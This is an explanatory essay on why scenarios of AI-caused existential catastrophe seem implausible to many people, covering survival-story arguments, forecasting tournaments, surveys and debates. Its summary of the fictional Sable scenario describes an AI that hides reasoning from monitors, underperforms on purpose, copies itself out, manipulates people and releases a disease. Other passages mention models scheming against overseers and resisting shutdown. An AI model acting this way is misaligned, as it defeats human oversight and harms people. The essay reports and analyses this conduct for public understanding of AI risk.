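# Why scenarios of AI-caused existential catastrophe strike many people as implausible, and the arguments for and against them

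## What the scenarios claim and how the argument for them runs

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and philosophers think that future AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces this worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity, through Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good in the mid-twentieth century, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed it systematically after 2000. Many informed people find the idea unbelievable, often before they have heard what steps it involves.

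### The terms

The two halves of the definition come apart. After extinction there are no people. After a permanent loss of control there may be plenty of people, some of them comfortable, but they no longer decide what happens to them and have no way of getting that power back. Writers draw the line in different places. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, keep the phrase "existential risk" for extinction, because most of the public debate is about that. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), separate four outcomes:

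- extinction;
- near-extinction, in which the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years;
- loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny;
- loss of control, in which AI systems rule politically but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

They count all of these except loss of control as the destruction of humanity. Mild but permanent rule by machines would therefore be an existential catastrophe under the broad definition but count as survival under theirs. Doom is less probable under a stricter definition, so the choice of definition affects any estimate.

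A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, including planning and persuasion. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff, which goes back to Good, is that an AI system that can improve AI systems would speed up its own improvement. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. The usual illustration is King Midas, who got exactly the wish he stated and then could not eat because his food turned to gold. A takeover occurs when AI systems gain control that humans cannot win back. None of these guarantees another. A superintelligence might have the goals its makers wanted, a misaligned system might be too weak to matter, and a takeover might leave everybody alive.

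### Two premises and four ways out

Cappelen and colleagues reduce the case for danger to two premises:

1. AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

"Extremely powerful" means having whatever capabilities it takes to threaten humanity's survival. Millions of systems of roughly human ability might be enough, without superintelligence, if they were in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy. The period in question is a few thousand years, and Cappelen and colleagues leave open whether the destruction happens through military weapons, an engineered virus, slow economic displacement or something else.

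The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Cappelen and colleagues want doubters to explain how that premise fails, and they call each such explanation a survival story. They ask for these stories because any account of doom sounds speculative when spelled out, and they suspect that accounts of survival would too. They identify four survival stories, and most of the familiar objections to AI risk fit one of them.

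**Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI systems from ever becoming extremely powerful. This category includes the objections that superintelligence is impossible, that intelligence is a bundle of abilities rather than a single scale, and that language models will never become that powerful. The objection that knowledge of the world comes from slow experiment also belongs here if the limit is low enough to keep AI systems harmless permanently. If experiment only slows them down, premise one still stands. Cappelen and colleagues respond similarly to doubts about language models, which they think bear more on the coming decades than on the coming millennia. Some of those doubts have also become less plausible. One was that making models larger could not give them the ability to plan, but AI systems have since become much better at long tasks.

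In a **cultural plateau**, humanity bans the research. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, gives similar advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer: "don't build one." A ban is hard to achieve because it needs wide agreement that the danger is real, it has to overcome the profits from AI, and each party that stops leaves its rivals free to continue. It also has to hold for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues think one of the likelier ways to get a ban is a warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable AI incident that alerts people to a larger danger. They admit that harm has a mixed record of leading to bans. Cars, for example, kill more than a million people a year, and nobody has banned them.

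**Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. Even a system that cared only about abstruse mathematics would meet this condition. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that an AI system would preserve people because it depends on them for energy and chips. Cappelen and colleagues reply that companies will build AI workers to advance one firm's interests over another's, that such systems will compete with people for scarce resources, and that people will try to control them. And if a perfectly indifferent system left for space, its makers would try to build one they could use.

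**Oversight.** Dangerous systems exist, but people reliably detect and disable them. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (He has since expressed concern about existential risk, mainly from malicious use.) Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would expect the attempt and prepare for it, for instance by keeping copies of itself elsewhere. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends at some point on a fallible person or switch, and that small risks add up. Suppose the chance of a fatal failure is one in a thousand each year. Humanity's chance of surviving is then about 95% over fifty years and about 5% over 3,000 years, so their argument depends heavily on the long period they chose. Expecting a catastrophe in the next few decades requires a separate reason to think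 the yearly risk is high.

One popular objection, that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does now, fits none of the four. It could be fair even if both premises are true, because it is about where people direct their attention and doesn't weaken the argument itself.

Humanity is destroyed only if every survival story fails, which lets Cappelen and colleagues turn the list into a calculation. Write *t* for the chance of a technical plateau, *c* for the chance of a cultural plateau if there is no technical one, *a* for the chance of alignment if both plateaus fail, and *o* for the chance that oversight works if everything else has failed. Then

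P(destruction) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

Someone who gives each story a 50% chance gets a 6.25% risk of catastrophe. Giving each 90% lowers the risk to one in ten thousand, and giving each 10% raises it to about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues think the 90% figures are unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more. In their simplest example, a person who is 80% sure of a plateau must still be at least 75% sure of alignment or oversight to keep the risk at or below 5%. The arithmetic is sound but settles little, because modest differences in the chance given to each story multiply into an enormous difference in the total risk. The highest of the three estimates above is more than 6,500 times the lowest.

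The list may also be too short. Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, describes a world of many superhuman systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can seize control because the others would stop it. Humanity survives there without any human oversight. Any story missing from the list makes the calculated risk too high, so Dung treats the result as an upper bound. The traditional method adds up particular routes to disaster and gives a lower bound, because it also misses some. Cappelen and colleagues accept the many-systems world as a fifth story and agree in principle that the result is an upper bound, but they doubt that the overestimate is large.

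### Svarc's reply

Premise two is the bolder of the two, and *Defending Alignment* (Svarc, 2025), which replies only on alignment, argues that Cappelen and colleagues have not justified it. Svarc grants that AI systems may have goals that conflict with those of some people, but points out that the same is true of nation-states. States plan for the long term, favour their own citizens and fight one another, yet nobody concludes from this alone that they will destroy humanity. That conclusion would need a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons together with some account of the people in charge of them. Cappelen and colleagues offer no comparable mechanism for AI.

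They do appeal to instrumental convergence, the claim that most final goals give reasons to seek survival, resources and influence. Svarc thinks this claim is too weak to support their argument. A father needs some money and standing to look after his children, but it does not follow that he is always better off with more. The argument requires the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI system's best course, all things considered, would be to pursue power even if that meant destroying humanity. Svarc finds no defence of that claim in the paper. Svarc adds that companies have a far stronger incentive to build systems that don't want to destroy humanity than systems that do.

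In their response, Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to the point about states and say that the exact force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation. But they argue that peace between states rests partly on deterrence, which requires each side to be able to hurt the other, and people may be unable to deter systems vastly stronger than themselves. They also cite newer experiments in which AI models schemed against their overseers or pretended to hold the values their trainers wanted.

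As first stated, premise two is that extremely powerful AI systems *will* destroy humanity, and Svarc is right that nothing in the paper shows this. By the end of the exchange, Cappelen and colleagues are defending a weaker claim, that alignment could well fail and that the chance is too large to ignore. This claim is harder to refute, and refuting the original premise does not refute it.

### The story of Sable

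Most people react to stories rather than premises. One of the most discussed stories fills the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. SuperSummary's study guide to the book gives the whole plot.

In the Sable scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, set in the near future, a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an AI system that has a lasting memory and performs better the more chips it runs on. Galvanic tests it overnight, running it for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips, on hard mathematical problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. Sable's reasoning drifts into a form that the company's monitoring tools cannot recognise, and in that form it concludes that it could accomplish more without its constraints. Because Galvanic will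 train later versions on whatever reasoning solved the problems, Sable reasons in a way that will carry its plan into those versions. According to a passage from the book reproduced in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable could also prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back to avoid attention.

The engineers are pleased with the results and release Sable to corporate customers. Copies on different networks begin to coordinate. They steal the file that makes up Sable and set one copy running where nobody is watching. Over the next months Sable gathers money, befriends isolated people, influences lobbyists, promotes robotics and sabotages rival AI companies. It does not yet make itself much more intelligent, because it has its own alignment problem and cannot be sure that a smarter successor would keep its goals.

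Sable cannot reach some military AI projects, and it still needs people to keep civilisation running, so it looks for a way to weaken humanity without wiping it out. It designs a contagious disease that gives its victims cancer, and a string of human mistakes lets the disease out of a laboratory. The world turns every available chip over to Sable's public version, which can work out a treatment for each patient. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead. Robots fill the empty jobs, and nobody objects to automation any more. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself safely, and it soon becomes a superintelligence. It covers the Earth with self-copying factories and power plants, and lets the oceans boil to cool this equipment. The remaining humans die, probably because Sable kills them, but possibly as a side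 effect.

All four survival stories fail in this scenario. No scientific barrier appears, nobody bans anything because nobody sees the danger, Sable has the wrong goals, and the monitoring tools fail on the one night that matters. The mass deaths begin well before Sable is a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict only how this scenario ends, not the events that lead there. They compare it to playing a strong chess program, where a human can foresee losing without foreseeing the moves. On the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, they explain that they chose the opening because it was plausible and easy to write. They list other possible openings, including one in which AI spreads through the economy for years without any breakthrough until, on an ordinary day, the systems could push people aside if they tried. They add that their case rests on the arguments in the rest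 of the book. On another page, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they made Sable's rise slow because a faster one would have felt less believable.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger seriously, still complained in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He mainly objected to the sudden gain from running on more chips, which puts all the danger in one system on one night, whereas many moderates expect several competing systems that improve over years. The gain may matter less than Alexander supposes, because AI in Context retold the story in a video with scaled-up versions of present-day systems and kept the outline. This shows that the story works without the sudden gain, but it does not make the remaining steps more likely.

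### Three families of scenario

The Sable story is a sudden-takeover scenario. Kasirzadeh calls this the "decisive" view of AI risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or cripples it permanently. The story spans three years, but it fits this view because a few hidden moves by one system decide the outcome, and by the time people notice a problem, they depend on the system that caused it.

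In the second family of scenarios, humanity loses control gradually, without any person or machine having to plot it. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" version starts from familiar harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs. Each is survivable, but together they weaken institutions until a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes a permanent collapse. In a related version, gradual disempowerment, people hand over one decision after another to AI because doing so benefits them, and eventually cannot take those decisions back.

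In the last family of scenarios, malicious people use AI to make a weapon, usually a pathogen, that they could not have made without it. The fear is that AI will make such technologies available to small groups. The AI system may be perfectly obedient, and it may be far from superintelligent.

Because the families rest on different assumptions, an objection that is fatal to one can miss another entirely.

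| Objection | Sudden takeover | Gradual loss of control | AI-made weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is impossible | Rules out the usual version, though not one with millions of human-level systems | Has little effect, since ordinary systems in wide use may be enough | Has little effect, since one dangerous skill may be enough |
| AI systems will not want to harm people | Removes the motive | Has little effect, since no hostile goal is necessary | Has none, since the motive is human |
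| People would notice and switch the system off | Works unless the system hides or has made itself indispensable | Is weaker, since there may be no obvious moment to act | Is weaker, since the user wants the system on |
| No disaster could kill everyone | Removes extinction but leaves permanent loss of control | Has little effect, since nobody need die | Removes extinction but leaves a collapse without recovery |

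Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses this point to criticize the survival stories themselves. If the danger is a slow weakening of connected systems, halting AI's technical progress does not end it, because existing AI keeps spreading through banks, armies and governments. Vredenburgh compares this to financial crises, which no single bank sets out to cause. Banks hold less and less cash in reserve over many years, and the system copes with each small shock until it meets one it cannot absorb. Warning shots are also less useful here, because such a system may look sturdy until shortly before it fails.

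Cappelen and colleagues reply that their scheme covers this case. If fairly weak AI systems led to human extinction over several centuries, those systems were by definition powerful enough to do it, so there was no technical plateau. On this reading, a technical plateau requires that AI never become capable of contributing to a catastrophe by any route, slow or fast. Doubters who rely on a plateau must therefore defend a much stronger claim than the common belief that machines will never be much cleverer than people.

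People who believe in the danger also have to keep the scenarios separate. Evidence that AI could help a terrorist make a pathogen is not evidence that an AI system would want to take over the world, and someone persuaded of the first may reasonably still find the Sable scenario implausible.

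## Who disbelieves the scenarios, and at which step

Someone who finds AI catastrophe implausible might doubt that very capable AI will arrive, that it will arrive soon, that it will have harmful goals, that it could defeat humanity, or that people would fail to stop it. Researchers have seldom asked about these steps separately, and many of their samples are small or unrepresentative, but their results still help narrow down which steps people doubt.

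### A persuasion experiment in 2016

In 2016 Scott Alexander, the blogger who later complained about the Sable story, asked readers of his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, to read an essay and rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. About three thousand people took part, according to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. The last digit of each person's birth date determined which of five essays they read. Four argued that AI is dangerous. The fifth, a placebo by Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and 70% of readers said they finished their essay.

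Average concern rose by half a point. Each of the four essays did better than the placebo, but none was clearly the best. A month later about two-thirds of the effect remained, though many participants had dropped out (one commenter counted 3,627 people in the first round and 2,347 in the second). Another commenter suspected that some readers were being polite to a blogger they liked. Alexander had asked only half the sample for a rating beforehand, so that the other half would have no earlier number to raise. Both halves gave similar results, but this does not rule out politeness.

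Alexander also asked how likely each step of the argument was, again on a ten-point scale.

| Step | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| People invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
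| A hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Readers gave the lowest ratings to a fast takeoff and to human-level AI this century. They gave higher ratings to AI hostility and human defeat, the steps that sound most like science fiction. Alexander found this encouraging because the argument does not strictly depend on either of the two lowest-rated steps. AI could become dangerous after 2100, or take decades to pass human level. Readers' concern also did not always match their ratings of the steps. One commenter found four people in the data who gave the top rating to human-level AI, hostility and human defeat, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2.

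The participants knew more about the debate than most people do. About 60% knew it fairly well, and only about 2% had never heard of it. The 38% with "a little familiarity" became 0.8 points more concerned, which was not clearly different from the change among the other participants. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people react when they first hear the argument.

The comments under the call for participants, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, include doubts that don't show up in the averages. One reader found it "violently counterintuitive" to call a machine intelligent if its only aim was to turn the universe into paperclips, a standard example of a misaligned goal. Another could accept that a system might run a paperclip factory, but not that it would go on to steal, hack and manipulate people too fast for anybody to notice. This second reader objected to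 the combination of ambition and speed, which none of Alexander's five questions asked about.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a larger test, a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers, along with superforecasters, people who have a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They estimated risks, explained their reasoning and could win money for persuading one another.

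The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups differed most over AI, where the superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.38%. Combining expert knowledge with forecasting skill did not produce the agreed figures the organisers had hoped for, as Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side.

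The format may have been partly to blame. Participants argued in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group. Many people in the effective altruism movement work on AI risk, and 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had been to one of its meetups.

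The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, this time with eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote, talked on video calls and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The institute reported that the sceptics' median estimate for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Debate contributed little even to that small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

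Misunderstanding does not explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor does disbelief in powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about four other things:

- how long AI will take to get far beyond human ability in every relevant domain;
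- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing every living human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The groups differed greatly on timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They nearly agreed on the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being.

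For the 0.12% estimate, the collaboration counted only extinction, or a collapse that left the world economy or population tiny for at least a million years. A permanent loss of control under which people lived comfortably would not have qualified, so the sceptics may think existential catastrophe in the broad sense is much more likely than 0.12%. Many of them did not find their own numbers reassuring, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

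The four disagreements stemmed partly from different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One of the best questions the groups found for narrowing their disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The participants' own figures implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

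Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so. Across this question and three about standard tests of language models, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and domain experts 24.6%.

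The institute has since set up a new panel of experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. But the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI companies that superintelligence is imminent.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 of the tournament's questions with known answers, which included ones on climate technology and weapons as well as AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture. Accuracy on these 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. On the AI questions, the sceptics were wrong about the speed of progress, which weakens the first of their four disagreements, but nobody has yet scored the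 other three.

### AI researchers and the public

The most quoted survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that questioned 2,778 of them in 2023. One version of its question asked for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was higher because a minority gave high estimates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that the median was 5% for three of the four versions and 10% for the other. Van Erven objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions leave unclear what the imagined AI can do and when.

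The answer format may matter more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect among experts, many of whom had already thought about the question. That is plausible, but until somebody repeats the test with AI researchers, the 5% figure is better evidence that few of them dismiss the risk than it is of how large they think the risk is.

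For the steps themselves, the most useful survey is small. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, questioned 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. (P(doom) is slang for a person's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe.) Field defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The shares who agreed with each statement were:

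| Statement | Agree |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 35% |
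| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% |

No single objection had majority support, but the objections tended to occur together. People who thought of AI as a tool also tended to think that humans could switch it off and that others exaggerated the danger. In terms of the survival stories, many of these experts were relying on both alignment and oversight, and both would look weaker if AI systems turned out to have goals of their own.

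Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew less about such ideas were less worried. But familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought others overstated the risk. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find a danger credible have more reason to read about it. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration are better evidence, and their views barely changed after 80 hours of reading and debate. Field also had participants read either a short warning about technology or a short news article that did not mention existential risk, and found no significant effect on their views. Only 87 people remained at that stage, so the study could have missed a small effect.

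In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard and then answered counterarguments and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Their mean estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Soares helped to write the study, and the respondents had chosen to attend, so the starting figure can't be generalized to the public. The contrast between newcomers and experts is more interesting, but it is based on only 25 people.

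*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) draws on responses from a much larger group, more than 4,000 researchers, collected in summer 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues suspected that a few powerful voices dominate public debate with extreme promises and threats. The researchers surveyed were more positive than the public about AI's benefits and shared the public's concern about disinformation.

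The public's views are hard to determine. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence a year later. People can also agree with that sentence without expecting AI to cause extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives figures from May and June 2026 for the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Members of the public put it at 35%, AI experts at 62% and superforecasters at 70%. The superforecasters, the group best known for doubting extinction, gave the highest chance of a serious accident or attack. They accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that the harm would grow until it killed everyone.

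The panel also estimated the chance of a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI remains a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but some still expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one on this scale could happen.

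### The statements from inside Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" and that they feared it could happen by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that this was not a marketing stunt and that executives soften their language in the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic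 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, though this doesn't show how many readers believed the warning. The United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, called that week for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said p(doom) had turned from an esoteric debate into a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and ordinary people. Others were angry or amused. The writer Cal Newport titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, and recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* said under its headline that the odds were slightly worse than the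 New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs.

The exchange bears on the common suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have owned any of his shares in the company, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right, since sincere insiders can share a mistaken assumption, and people who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely to work on it.

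Hubinger's 10% is also far from typical. For a disaster that kills only a tenth of humanity, the median expert on the 2026 panel gave 5% by 2050, even if progress is rapid. His remark about the missing plan probably deserves more weight than his number, because it describes the current state of work he leads, while the number depends on every disputed step in the argument.

### Where the two sides part

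Coxon and his critics could in principle be disagreeing about values, such as how bad extinction would be or how much risk progress justifies. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI risk into five kinds of premises: current or past facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Then they paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, found 7,526 contradictory pairs, and looked for the premises on which each pair differed.

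About 40% of the basic disagreements were over causes, 26% over forecasts, 19% over facts and 11% over values, although facts made up 39% of the premises. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, are a typical pair. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually, with defensive AI systems keeping the harmful ones in check. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and modifying themselves, and thinks there would be no second chance after the first fatal failure.

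Podcast guests are not a representative sample of any group, and what they say in public may not be what convinced them. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which supports the extraction more than the later sorting into kinds of disagreement. But Koçak and colleagues reached much the same conclusion as the 2023 collaboration by a different method, which makes that conclusion more credible.

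The optimists' most common argument in the podcast was that no credible near-term path leads to superintelligence. This doubt has held up worst. In 2016, Alexander's readers rated the likelihood of human-level AI this century only slightly above the middle of the scale. By 2023, even the sceptical forecasters thought something close to it was about 90% likely. Many of Field's experts still doubted that current methods would reach that level, and some people still do. But among those who have studied the question most closely, disbelief has largely moved to later steps. These sceptics doubt that dangerous goals would be common, that AI could kill everyone, or that society would be too slow to react.

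Moderate doubts at several steps can multiply into a tiny final estimate. As a rough illustration, suppose that catastrophe by 2100 requires powerful AI and also requires the concerned group to be right on all four points that divided the 2023 groups. Starting from the probability their own group gave to powerful AI, a sceptic who gives each point about a 19% chance arrives at 0.12%, and a concerned participant who gives each about 69% arrives at 20%. The two differ by less than a factor of four on any one point, but by a factor of more than 160 in their final estimates. Real participants surely did not spread their doubts so evenly, and some of the sceptics distrusted the whole practice of reasoning through a long series of steps, so persuading them on any single step would change little.

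## Is the first reaction a bias or a sound judgement?

Plenty of people feel that AI catastrophe is absurd before they have considered any particular step in the argument. The feeling is evidence against the danger only if people have it more often about imaginary dangers than about real ones. In probability terms, its weight is the ratio

P(the scenario feels absurd | the danger is imaginary) ÷ P(the scenario feels absurd | the danger is real).

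If this ratio is 10, the feeling should multiply a person's odds against the danger by 10. If it is 1, because people would find the scenario absurd whether or not the danger was real, the feeling should not change those odds. Someone who explains disbelief as a bias is arguing that the ratio is close to 1. Such an explanation can show that the feeling is not evidence against the danger, but it gives no reason to think the danger is real.

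### Why people might disbelieve in a real danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collected many such explanations in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He relied on experiments about other kinds of judgement because, as he acknowledged, nobody had yet run any on existential risk.

The best supported explanation is availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study, participants thought that accidents kill as many people as disease, although disease kills about sixteen times as many. A follow-up found that such errors closely tracked what newspapers reported. Floods are a closer parallel. People on flood plains often refuse even heavily subsidised insurance, and a 1962 study suggested that they didn't worry about losses greater than those from the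 worst flood they had recently experienced. Dams can make this worse, because they stop the small floods and people then take fewer precautions. When a rare large flood comes, it does so much damage that average yearly losses rise. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so people would probably struggle to believe in it however likely it was. But the same is true of an alien invasion, so availability doesn't help to identify which unprecedented dangers are real.

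There is much less evidence that people doubt these scenarios because they resemble science fiction. Yudkowsky suspected that the phrase "end of the world" makes people think as they do about myths and films, where predictions need no expertise and a sad ending is a matter of taste. He called this an anecdotal observation, and none of the experiments he described tests whether people believe something less when it resembles a film. The physicist Michael Nielsen also lists strangeness among the barriers in *ASI existential risk* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He grants that ignoring wild-sounding scenarios is usually a good idea, but points to the French aristocrats of the 1780s, who could not conceive of a republic that was only a few years away. Novelists have written about both video calls and time travel, so whether something appears in fiction is a poor guide to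 whether it will happen.

People may also underestimate compound growth. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years, but someone who expects it to grow by the same amount each year will predict that it will be only 11 times as large. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters underestimated progress by more than AI experts did, as in the 2022 tournament, and so did the public, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. These results concern only the speed of progress. They are consistent with people underestimating compounding but don't confirm it, since a forecaster can understand compounding and still doubt that a trend will last.

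The subject is also unpleasant, and Nielsen thinks people naturally don't want to believe that mass death is plausible, or to think about it. Psychologists call the general tendency motivated scepticism. People tend to ask whether the evidence compels them to accept an unwelcome conclusion, but only whether it allows them to accept a welcome one. In experiments that Yudkowsky describes, Taber and Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and reading an apparently balanced selection made their views more extreme. Those who knew the most about politics were more prone to this.

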